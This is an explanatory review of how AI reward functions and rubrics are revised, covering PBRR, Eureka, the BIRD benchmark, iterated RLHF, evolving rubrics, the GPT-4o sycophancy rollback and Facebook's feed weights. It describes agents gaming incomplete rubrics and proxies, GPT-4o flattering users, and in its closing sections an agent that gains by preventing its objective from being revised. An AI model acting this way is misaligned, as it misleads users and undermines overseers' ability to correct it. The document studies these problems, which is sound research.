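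### Why the alternatives failed

The tomato world is simple enough to show what went wrong. Under the original proxy, the agent goes straight to the sprinkler. Residual reward modelling then compares these runs, and the better ones happen to water a few tomatoes on the way. The correction raises the reward for watering those tomatoes, so the next agent visits the same area, and the comparisons never cover the tomatoes in the other half of the world. Cao and colleagues had reported good results on robot tasks, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxies in those tasks already led agents part of the way to the true goal.

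Learning the reward function from scratch led to a different failure. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned function gave the agent reward whenever it stood on a square with a tomato, whereas the true function gives reward only for the first visit. The agent therefore stayed on one square. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare this with the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues studied. Performance rose and fell as comparisons were added instead of improving steadily, so a principal who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop collecting them.

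PBRR needed both its new loss and its new way of choosing comparisons. With the ordinary loss, it gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did, as in the four-option example. Residual reward modelling with PBRR's loss but its own way of choosing comparisons still needed more data than PBRR in every task except traffic.

PBRR doesn't need a good reference policy. It performed about as well when the reference was a randomly initialised network, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the range of behaviour that network covers. The written proxy reward matters more. When they replaced it with a random reward function in the tomato world, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance.

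Other tests gave the proxy a different error. One proxy was the true reward for the traffic task without the term for vehicle speed, its main measure of traffic flow. This is a clear case of an incomplete objective, and PBRR repaired it after one round of 361 comparisons. PBRR also repaired an epidemic proxy that gave critical cases one-twentieth of their proper weight, an error of weighting rather than omission.

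### What the repairs leave uncertain

A formula, rather than a person, made all of these comparisons, using the true reward with some random error. Its answers therefore always reflected the missing attribute, whereas human judges might not think of political cost, or might be unable to tell how high it was from a record of lockdown rules. In the tomato world, PBRR did worse when the experimenters increased the random error enough that a judge who had been right 90 per cent of the time would be right only 75 per cent.

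The number of comparisons may also be impractical. Two rounds of the epidemic task require 12,482 comparisons, which would take about 208 hours at one minute each, and a minute is fast for comparing two full histories of an epidemic. A principal could save effort by ranking the runs instead, because each round includes only 158 different runs, and a consistent ranking of them would determine the results of all 6,241 comparisons in that round.

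PBRR's theorems don't fully cover the experiments. One set shows that the total value lost during learning grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. It assumes that the value of a run depends linearly on known features, and it applies to a version of PBRR that sometimes ignores the reference policy and compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. The experimenters left this step out of the four tasks because it is intractable there. They tested the full version in three random worlds with six states each. Losses grew more slowly than the square root, which is consistent with the theorem, but the test used much narrower confidence limits than the theorem requires.

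Another theorem shows that, in PBRR without the extra step, if the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. This assumes that the principal makes no mistakes, compares every run either policy could produce, and judges runs by how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The four main tests met none of these conditions, since they used noisy answers, samples of runs and total reward. The guarantee also depends on how good the reference policy is, and it means almost nothing when that policy is random.

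Finally, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents on them, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done. The new agents reached near-optimal performance in the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new agent for no longer than the agents used during the repair, which is a form of early stopping. The repair had removed only the errors that this much optimisation could expose, and others remained in the reward.

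### Revision by hand

Most designers revise rewards without any such method. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on ten research papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. Eight of the teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of attributes, trained an agent, looked at the result and changed the weights or attributes until they were satisfied.

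In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether trial and error produces rewards that suit only the agent the designer happened to use. They trained agents on many reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true task. Then they changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones, so a reward function that ranked high under one set-up could rank low under another on the same task.

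Booth and colleagues also set 30 experts a reward-design task under controlled conditions and again found rewards overfitted in this way. The experts also usually judged each action in each state separately and gave better ones more reward, which is a problem because an agent maximises total reward. For example, a designer might give 1 point for passing a checkpoint in a race and 20 for finishing, since finishing is better. An agent that can circle back and pass the checkpoint 100 times would then earn more by doing that than by finishing.

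These findings complicate interactive revision because a principal judges a reward by the behaviour of an agent trained on it. If the agent improves after a revision, the new reward may be closer to what the principal wants, or it may only suit that agent's learning algorithm. The principal can find out by training a different agent on the same reward. Other researchers often can't repeat this check from the published papers, because only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

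### Letting a language model rewrite the reward

In 2024, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which automates trial and error. It repeats four steps.

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as computer programs.
2. Eureka trains an agent on each one.
3. It measures how well each agent does the task and keeps the reward that produced the best agent.
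4. The language model receives this score, together with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes a new set of rewards based on the best one.

In one example, Eureka used a language model to write eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agents trained on these rewards had success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Eureka kept the best reward and prompted the model to revise it.

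*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing systems of this kind. The paper tests six published methods on 21 tasks: ten with a robot arm, five with simple simulated bodies, four with robots that assist people, for instance by feeding them, and two in which a humanoid robot must walk or crawl. Five of the methods train 40 agents per search, in five rounds of eight, and the sixth trains only four.

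REvolve, a method that keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of only the best one, did best overall. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices by adding each to existing methods, and only four clearly helped:

- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work
- giving it a summary of the feedback instead of the full record
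- scoring candidates by success at the task
- using the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training, not the final version

Most of the other methods, including many the researchers had proposed themselves, had small or uncertain effects. The researchers built two new methods from simple components after trying only 24 combinations, and these ranked first and second. The ranking stayed the same when they left out every task they had used during development.

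### Do more rounds of revision help?

The gains shrank as the rounds went on. According to the paper, this happened because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly changed the weights. If so, later rounds could correct a bad trade-off between attributes already in the reward, but were unlikely to add a missing one.

A separate experiment with Eureka on the ten robot-arm tasks fixed the number of candidate rewards at 16 and varied how many the language model wrote at a time. The options ranged from writing all 16 at once without feedback to writing one and revising it 15 times. The choice made little difference in seven tasks. In the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so feedback helped on tasks that a first attempt didn't already solve.

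More rounds also didn't bring the rewards closer to the *reference reward*, the one supplied with each benchmark. The researchers measured distance on a scale where 0 means two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards from four methods started roughly 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward. Over five rounds, the distance grew significantly in 10 of the 40 combinations of method and task and shrank significantly in only one. The rewards still improved as training signals. The reference reward doesn't capture everything that matters, so failing to get closer to it isn't necessarily a bad sign.

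### When the score itself is incomplete

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents to check the scores against human judgement. They rated whether the agent in each clip had completed the task and, on most tasks, whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness.

On the humanoid tasks, 9 of the 67 agents earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. This is limited evidence, because agents with low scores looked unnatural too, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were at the bottom of the scale. Two policies that the researchers wrote by hand to exploit the reference reward are better evidence. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, yet both earned about as much as the nine trained agents.

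The way a robot touches a patient matters to the principal, even if a strange gait may not. A simulated robot trained to scratch an itch also earned more than 75 per cent of its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so the problem wasn't simply that force had been left out. The robot scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences, which the search hadn't used.

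Only two people rated the clips, and both had co-written the paper and knew the study's purpose. Their ratings agreed well on the 24 clips that both rated for completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but less well on the 17 that both rated for naturalness, where it was 0.54. The sample is too small to estimate how often these searches go wrong, though a force of 3 kilonewtons is clearly too much.

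Some methods in BIRD replace the benchmark's score with a model that evaluates images of the agent. This model would have to detect whatever the written reward leaves out. Images were often not enough even for people. The raters' judgements of completion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 on the assistance tasks, where success depends on contact that the camera may not show.

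The automated judge was also least accurate when agents did well. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of the highest-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore get its least accurate feedback in the later rounds, when the agents perform best.

### What a correction has to include

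The recommender example shows why only some feedback can repair an omission. Suppose the agent has optimised revenue plus engagement quality (A + B) and reached (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The next table shows three comparisons the designers might make.

| Comparison | Scores under A + B | Scores as the evaluator sees them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's result and another of its runs, (6, 8, 0, 0) | 14.14 and 6 + 8 = 14 | 14.14 and 14 | The proxy looks correct |
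| The agent's result and the original ranking, (1, 1, 7, 7) | 14.14 and 2 | 14.14 and 16 | The proxy is wrong |
| The same pair, judged by someone who assumes well-being is always 7 | 14.14 and 2 | 21.14 and 16 | The proxy looks correct |

The first comparison can't show that diversity (C) and well-being (D) matter, because both are 0 in each run. Residual reward modelling had the same problem in the tomato world. The second comparison works because the original ranking still has plenty of both. In the third comparison, the evaluator can't see the damage to well-being, and the gain in revenue and engagement quality outweighs the loss of diversity.

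After the second comparison, a correction might subtract w points for each unit by which diversity and well-being fall short of 7. This fits PBRR's loss well because it leaves the score of the preferred outcome unchanged. The new reward is

A + B − w(14 − C − D),

which ranks the original ranking above the agent's result if w is greater than about 0.87. An agent that optimises the new reward with w just above that level reaches a true utility of about 19.95, close to the maximum of 20.

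The new reward has the same form as an impact penalty with the starting state as its baseline. Revising a reward with PBRR can therefore produce something like a reward that refers to the full state, but only after the principal has seen that a change was bad.

But one comparison isn't enough to determine the right correction. The answer is equally consistent with a correction that penalizes revenue and engagement quality. The next agent would then reduce both to 0. If it left diversity and well-being at 7, true utility would be 14. The designers would also have to compare that result with the original ranking, and the new answer would be evidence against this correction.

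The principal must also test the agent in situations where the omission has visible effects. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses these situations for the designer. In each round, the method picks a new environment that is predicted to be informative about the true reward, and the designer then revises the reward. In tests that started from six different environments, this produced better rewards than picking environments at random or picking those that a simple rule rated hardest.

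Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which a designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped. But the designer in these tests was a program that already had the true reward, so it could respond correctly to any failure it was shown. A human designer could also recognise a crash easily, but would find it harder to notice a slow decline in something nobody measures.

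## What has happened when developers revised the objectives of language models and recommender systems?

In published experiments with language models, revised objectives usually do better than fixed ones, though often by only a few points. Revisions to widely used products have gone less smoothly. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, and Facebook took about three years to remove the weight its ranking formula gave to angry reactions.

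### Repeating RLHF

In a single round of RLHF, people compare answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. Training then changes the model, and its answers look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from. *Iterated RLHF* collects new comparisons as the model changes:

1. The current language model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
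3. Developers train a reward model on these choices.
4. They optimise the language model against the reward model, then return to step 1.

This is interactive revision with a learned proxy. The proxy can account for an attribute missing from the objective without anyone naming it, but only if the people who compare the answers notice it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this loop on AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulated RLHF experiments. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its rating of an answer, the *gold score*, also served as the true reward. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of optimisation. They ran almost every set-up with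 eight random seeds.

They varied three parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' together; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward to optimise | The latest reward model; the average or the minimum of all reward models' scores; one model with averaged parameters |
| Language model at the start of a round | The original model; the last round's final model; a blend of the last round's starting and final models |

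In the first round, the language model badly overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues measured how far its answers had moved from the original model's by KL divergence, and beyond about 200 the gold score fell below zero. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original each time kept a positive gold score even beyond that divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model had learned from. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

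Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. This was partly because it had more data, four times as much by the fourth round as a reward model trained on the latest round alone. But training on only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. Comparing answers from a model that had already been optimised therefore helped, apart from any benefit of having more comparisons.

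Combining reward models achieved less. Averaging the small reward models' scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, using the average or the minimum score gave results close to those from pooling all the comparisons.

### Recovering from an early mistake

Language models that continued from the last round's final model didn't recover from early overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Models trained with the same way of sampling comparisons, but restarted from the original each time, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, because after prolonged optimisation a model's answers vary too little for further training to improve them. Blending helped on average, but it couldn't recover the most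 badly overoptimised runs either.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's game, each new proxy takes effect in the state that the last one left behind, so the agent can't start afresh. A language model developer, however, can discard a damaged model and keep the comparisons it produced. The limit in Proposition 4 on how far the agent may move between checks therefore matters less in a laboratory than after release, when developers can still restore an old model but can't undo what the new one did to its users.

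The simulated judge also made the problem easier, because its verdicts were correct by definition. Raters who always assume that the recommender's well-being is 7 would repeat their mistake in every round. Even a successful correction can undo other improvements. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), later rounds of RLHF suppressed a bias that earlier rounds had amplified, but lost some of the improvement in answer quality.

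Developers can also correct a reward model without new comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it in several stages, each time reweighting the old comparisons to suit the current language model. The method reached a higher final reward than ordinary RLHF, but it can't reveal an attribute that none of the old comparisons reflect.

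### Rubrics as lists of attributes

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. A second language model, the *grader*, checks which criteria an answer meets. A common formula for the reward is

R = Σₖ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ, with the lower sum taken over positive weights only.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion is met and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. A rubric is therefore a proxy over named attributes, and anyone can read it to see what it covers.

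*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility or the claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The paper treats the second addition as a merit that the rubric overlooks, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a revision that rewarded this claim would reward an error.

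Rubrics can also fail because of their weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right dose and 1 point for each of ten presentation criteria. An answer with the wrong dose that meets all ten presentation criteria scores 10 out of 15, while one with the right dose that meets only four of them scores 9. One repair is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

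### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues start with rubrics written by people and add to them at every training step. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from a comparison model, either the original model or the version from the previous step. Another language model, the *extractor*, looks for differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs that an answer is exploiting the rubric. It turns each difference into a weighted criterion. A final pass merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.

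They justify the method with a bound on the error in a single training update:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁.

The left side is the distance between the update the true reward would produce, g_U, and the update the rubric produces, g_R. On the right, ‖w_I‖₁ is the total size of the missing criteria's weights, and the square root measures how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers the bound.

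The bound is of little use for long training, because small errors in the same direction can add up over many updates, as they do when an agent gradually removes well-being from a recommender. It also assumes that the listed criteria have the right weights, but the extractor sets the new weights itself.

The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The next table compares fixed human rubrics with the two versions of the method. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a baseline, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

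| Test | Before training | Fixed human rubrics | Criteria added, compared with original model | Criteria added, compared with previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 38.1 |

The gain of about 8 points on AlpacaEval is the most striking, but judges tend to prefer longer answers. When the test corrects for this (second row), the advantage over fixed rubrics shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points, and fixed rubrics lose their whole advantage over the untrained model.

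Comparison with the previous step did slightly better than comparison with the original model on three of the four measures, even though recent versions may share a fault that the original lacks. Comparing answers seemed to matter. When the extractor saw only one answer at a time, the AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1.

The principal no longer has to write the new criteria, but each prompt requires eight extra comparisons at every step, and the grader has more to check. The human rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for general questions and 18 for expert ones, so adding eight lengthens them by about 77 and 44 per cent respectively. Someone should also check the criteria the extractor writes. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the paper's sample of new criteria is mostly about protecting human neurons. This may only be an error in the figure, but a grader would have applied such criteria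 without flagging a problem.

### Deciding which criteria to keep

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of the same name with rubrics that changed at every step. DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters, searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and used the results to write initial criteria, which applied throughout training. During training, it read a group of DR Tulu's answers, with their searches, and proposed additional criteria.

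Positive criteria rewarded strengths or new knowledge that the existing list didn't. Negative criteria penalised faults that had appeared, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. In one demonstration, the model began to put Python code in a literature survey, which the initial rubric didn't cover. After a new criterion penalised this, the code became less common.

To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues dropped any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and from the rest kept those with the largest spread of scores. This is efficient because the training method compares answers within a group, so a criterion that scores them all equally provides no training signal. But a large spread isn't the same as high sensitivity, the property that Theorem 3 uses to choose attributes. If every run of the recommender has already reduced well-being to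 0, a criterion about well-being gives all of them the same score, and the rule discards it.

Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The quality of the initial rubrics mattered about as much. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, rubrics based on web searches led to an average score of 56.7 on four tests, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written without searching and 54.8 for a single general rubric.

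The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on 16 GPUs, though the evolving rubrics account for only part of that. The rubrics didn't depend on a large judge model. When the small model that Shao and colleagues had started from wrote the criteria and did the grading itself, training still raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 using stronger models.

Within a single training run, a higher reward usually went with better test results, but the run with the highest reward didn't always have the best results. Shao and colleagues suspect this is because the tests use different judges and emphasise qualities their training rubrics missed.

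### Does the objective have to keep changing?

Several projects in 2026 revised rubrics because fixed ones stop distinguishing good answers from better ones. In *DRACO* (2026), scores under fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s within about 25 steps and stayed there. With changing rubrics, scores averaged 66.9 and 74.2 per cent in two versions of the method, because the rubric generator looked for criteria that some answers would fail. The answers weren't worse, since those from the main method scored 91.3 per cent when graded by the fixed rubrics, which their training hadn't used.

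The projects differ in when they revise their rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the language model, since a fixed rubric may be too strict early in training and too easy later. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubrics only when scores have stayed saturated for some time, and returns to training the language model once the rubrics stop improving.

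Changing a rubric makes progress harder to measure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that a better score may reflect a different standard instead of a better model. *RARE* (2026) avoids this problem with a controlled comparison. It took a checkpoint from the training of a script-writing model and continued training separately under the old rubric and a revised one, with the same data in the same order. Under fixed measures of quality, the model trained with the revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after 20. The single revision thus caused a small improvement that was still growing.

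Results from another project cast doubt on the need to keep revising. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a record of past answers and rubric changes and consult it before each revision. A revision may correct a flaw the model is exploiting, raise a standard it has already met or leave the rubric alone. Their best results beat the strongest alternative by 1.5 to 3.5 points on seven tests. But they recovered most of that gain by starting a new run with the final rubric from an earlier one and leaving it unchanged. Revising during training added only 0.1 to 0.4 points, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the variation between repeated tests of the same model.

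These two experiments suggest that revision helps mainly by finding missing criteria, and that the timing of each criterion matters less. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the objective has to keep changing because it can never include every attribute at once, whereas developers can keep adding criteria to a rubric. Wu and colleagues still needed a run with revisions to discover the final rubric, and a different model might find other ways to exploit it.

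*RubricArmor* (2026) notes that rubrics revised during training adapt only to behaviour the model has already produced. It therefore simulates attempts to exploit a rubric beforehand and repairs the flaws they expose. This can catch a flaw before training reinforces behaviour that exploits it, but only if a simulated attempt exposes the flaw.

### Better grading doesn't add a missing criterion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons a rubric score can be misleading: the grader may misjudge a listed criterion, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with fixed rubrics, using either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three more capable models checked the results.

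With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's rating soon levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, and in science from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong grader it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. Many errors were simple, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

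The strong grader didn't solve the second problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. The trained model improved mostly in completeness and in mentioning what the rubrics listed, while its factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse.

The judges without a rubric were also language models, so their preference isn't a definitive measure of quality. Still, the result fits what the theory predicts for an incomplete objective. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that they could tell when training against the weak grader had stopped helping, without consulting the panel, by measuring how much the model's answers still changed when it could read the rubric. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rating. It would help a developer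 stop in time, but it wouldn't reveal which criterion was missing.

### A new signal that made ChatGPT sycophantic

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the objective of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made the model worse. The updated version, released over 24 and 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

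OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

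A new signal can do this even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Training favours the flattering answer once user ratings carry more than a third of the weight in the total reward.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials rely on measures like thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, which, like the new reward, would rise if users liked being flattered. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

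This revision used more information about users than before, but it still moved the objective away from what the company wanted. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to the goal but slower to observe. It also promised tests for sycophancy and said that poor behaviour could block a model's release even when its metrics looked good.

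OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes released together. Without a version of the model that included every change except the user ratings, nobody outside the company can tell how much harm the ratings did on their own. The episode is better evidence about whether planned checks catch such problems, because every planned measurement missed this one. Real use exposed it, and OpenAI began rolling back the release four days after starting it.

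### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

Facebook's main feed, like the recommender in the example, uses a formula to rank posts by predicted behaviour. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed's goal would change from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result and presented the change as good for their well-being.

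The formula counted interactions because it had no direct measure of how meaningful they were. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using internal documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. In the recommender example's terms, the designers wanted to add well-being (D) to the objective but added another measure of engagement (B).

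According to the same report, company researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now spread further. In 2020, the company reduced the boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want a broader change if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, as measured by the same formula that the change would have corrected.

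Facebook took longer to remove the weight on angry reactions. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported the changes in the *Washington Post* in October 2021, also from internal documents. In 2017, an angry reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook cut this to four in 2018, later to one and a half, and in September 2020 to zero. Staff had warned early on that the extra weight might favour spam and clickbait, and by 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. After the final cut, they found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

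With a weight of zero, angry reactions neither raise nor lower a post's score. A post that enraged people could still rank higher because of the comments it provoked. In August 2021, Facebook said that it would also rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

These accounts document what the company changed and what its staff believed, but they can't establish how much the 2018 formula affected public life, because elections, a pandemic and changes in who used Facebook happened in the same years. A company spokesman told the *Journal* that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Separating these causes would require a comparable population whose feed kept the old formula.

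Even a randomised trial among users would miss part of the effect. If half the users had kept the old ranking, publishers and political parties would still have written angrier posts to reach the other half, and both halves would have seen those posts. The difference between the groups would understate the harm. A company that tests each revision on a small share of its users may therefore approve one whose main harm appears only after everybody has it.

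## Can the agent exploit the revisions?

An agent can exploit revisions in two ways. It can respond to each corrected objective with the closest behaviour that the correction doesn't cover, or it can influence which objective it gets next. Any strong optimiser may do the first, even without information about future revisions. Influencing the next objective raises the agent's score only if that score depends on what happens after the revision.

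### The nearest behaviour that a correction allows

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that penalising one bad behaviour often leads an agent to a very similar one. If option X scores highest and the designers add a penalty to exclude it, whatever made X score highly is still in the objective. The next-best option is therefore often the one most like X that the penalty misses.

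Yudkowsky's example is a system that maximises human happiness. While it has few options, it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, giving people heroin becomes its best option. The programmers penalise that, and the system switches to cocaine. They penalise it for administering any drug, and it plans to pay people to do so instead. Each correction seems to work until the system gains new options, and eventually the system is too capable for the programmers to edit.

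The argument applies only if the agent searches for whatever best serves a goal, there are too many options for anyone to check them all, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess doesn't meet the third, because a designer can define checkmate exactly and doesn't need to list bad moves.

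Developers build milder versions of a system that maximises something and excludes the bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. For example, Shao and colleagues added negative criteria to DR Tulu's rubrics. A commenter on the entry replies that nobody reasonable would build the full version, because it is obviously doomed.

Arbital recommends listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. This resembles a freeze, and it too rules out good options nobody has listed.

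### When a series of corrections ends

With a finite number of options, the corrections can end. Suppose each correction permanently lowers the score of the unwanted option the agent has just chosen to below that of the best acceptable option, and changes no other scores. Then the agent needs at most one correction for each unwanted option that originally outscored the best acceptable one. In the four-option example used to explain PBRR, only one bad option outscored the best one, so one correction was enough.

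The recommender's designers could add a minimum of 5 for each attribute that collapses. With a minimum for diversity (C), an agent that optimises revenue plus engagement quality (A + B) reaches (6.12, 6.12, 5, 0). True utility rises from 14.14 to 17.25, but well-being (D) is still 0. A second minimum, for well-being, raises true utility to its optimum of 20. Two corrections are enough here because only two attributes were missing and each correction fully protects one of them.

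If well-being had a hundred separate attributes, one for each community on the platform, and each correction protected one community, the designers might need a hundred corrections. The number also grows quickly when unwanted behaviour can vary along several dimensions. If each correction covers a tenth of the range along every dimension, one dimension takes ten corrections, but six could take a million. A general correction, such as "don't reduce any community's well-being", avoids this, but to write one the designers have to recognise what the bad cases have in common.

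The series of revisions may never end if each one replaces the last, as when the recommender alternates between A + B and C + D. Corrections may also stop for a while and then become necessary again, because a stronger search can find options that a weaker one missed. Longer training found such options in PBRR's insulin task.

### Why an agent might resist revision

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in their game that the agent adopts every new proxy. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why a capable agent might not. An agent that maximises expected utility judges every possible future by its current utility function, including futures in which it has a different one. Continuing to maximise the current function usually scores better by that function than switching to another. Learning that its designers meant to give it another goal doesn't change this, because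 the agent also judges that information by its current goal.

Suppose the recommender's agent scores A + B every month and has reached (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The designers plan to give it a complete objective after the first month, which will move the platform to (5, 5, 5, 5), where A + B is only 10. The agent could prevent the revision by giving up 10 points once.

| Months the agent plans for | Total A + B if it accepts the revision | Total A + B if it prevents the revision |
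|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.14 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 34.14 | 32.43 |
| 4 | 44.14 | 46.57 |
| 12 | 124.14 | 159.71 |

The agent gains by preventing the revision if it plans for four months or more, although this lowers the principal's true utility by 5.86 units in every month after the first. The agent has this incentive even without a drive for self-preservation, because the revision would make its current objective harder to satisfy.

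Designers could add a penalty for resistance or deception, but Soares and colleagues expect this to fail for the same reason as other patches. The agent would still gain from resisting, so it would have reason to look for a form of resistance that the penalty doesn't cover. They argue that designers should instead remove the incentive to resist.

### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of revision, a shutdown button. The agent acts, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down after a press.

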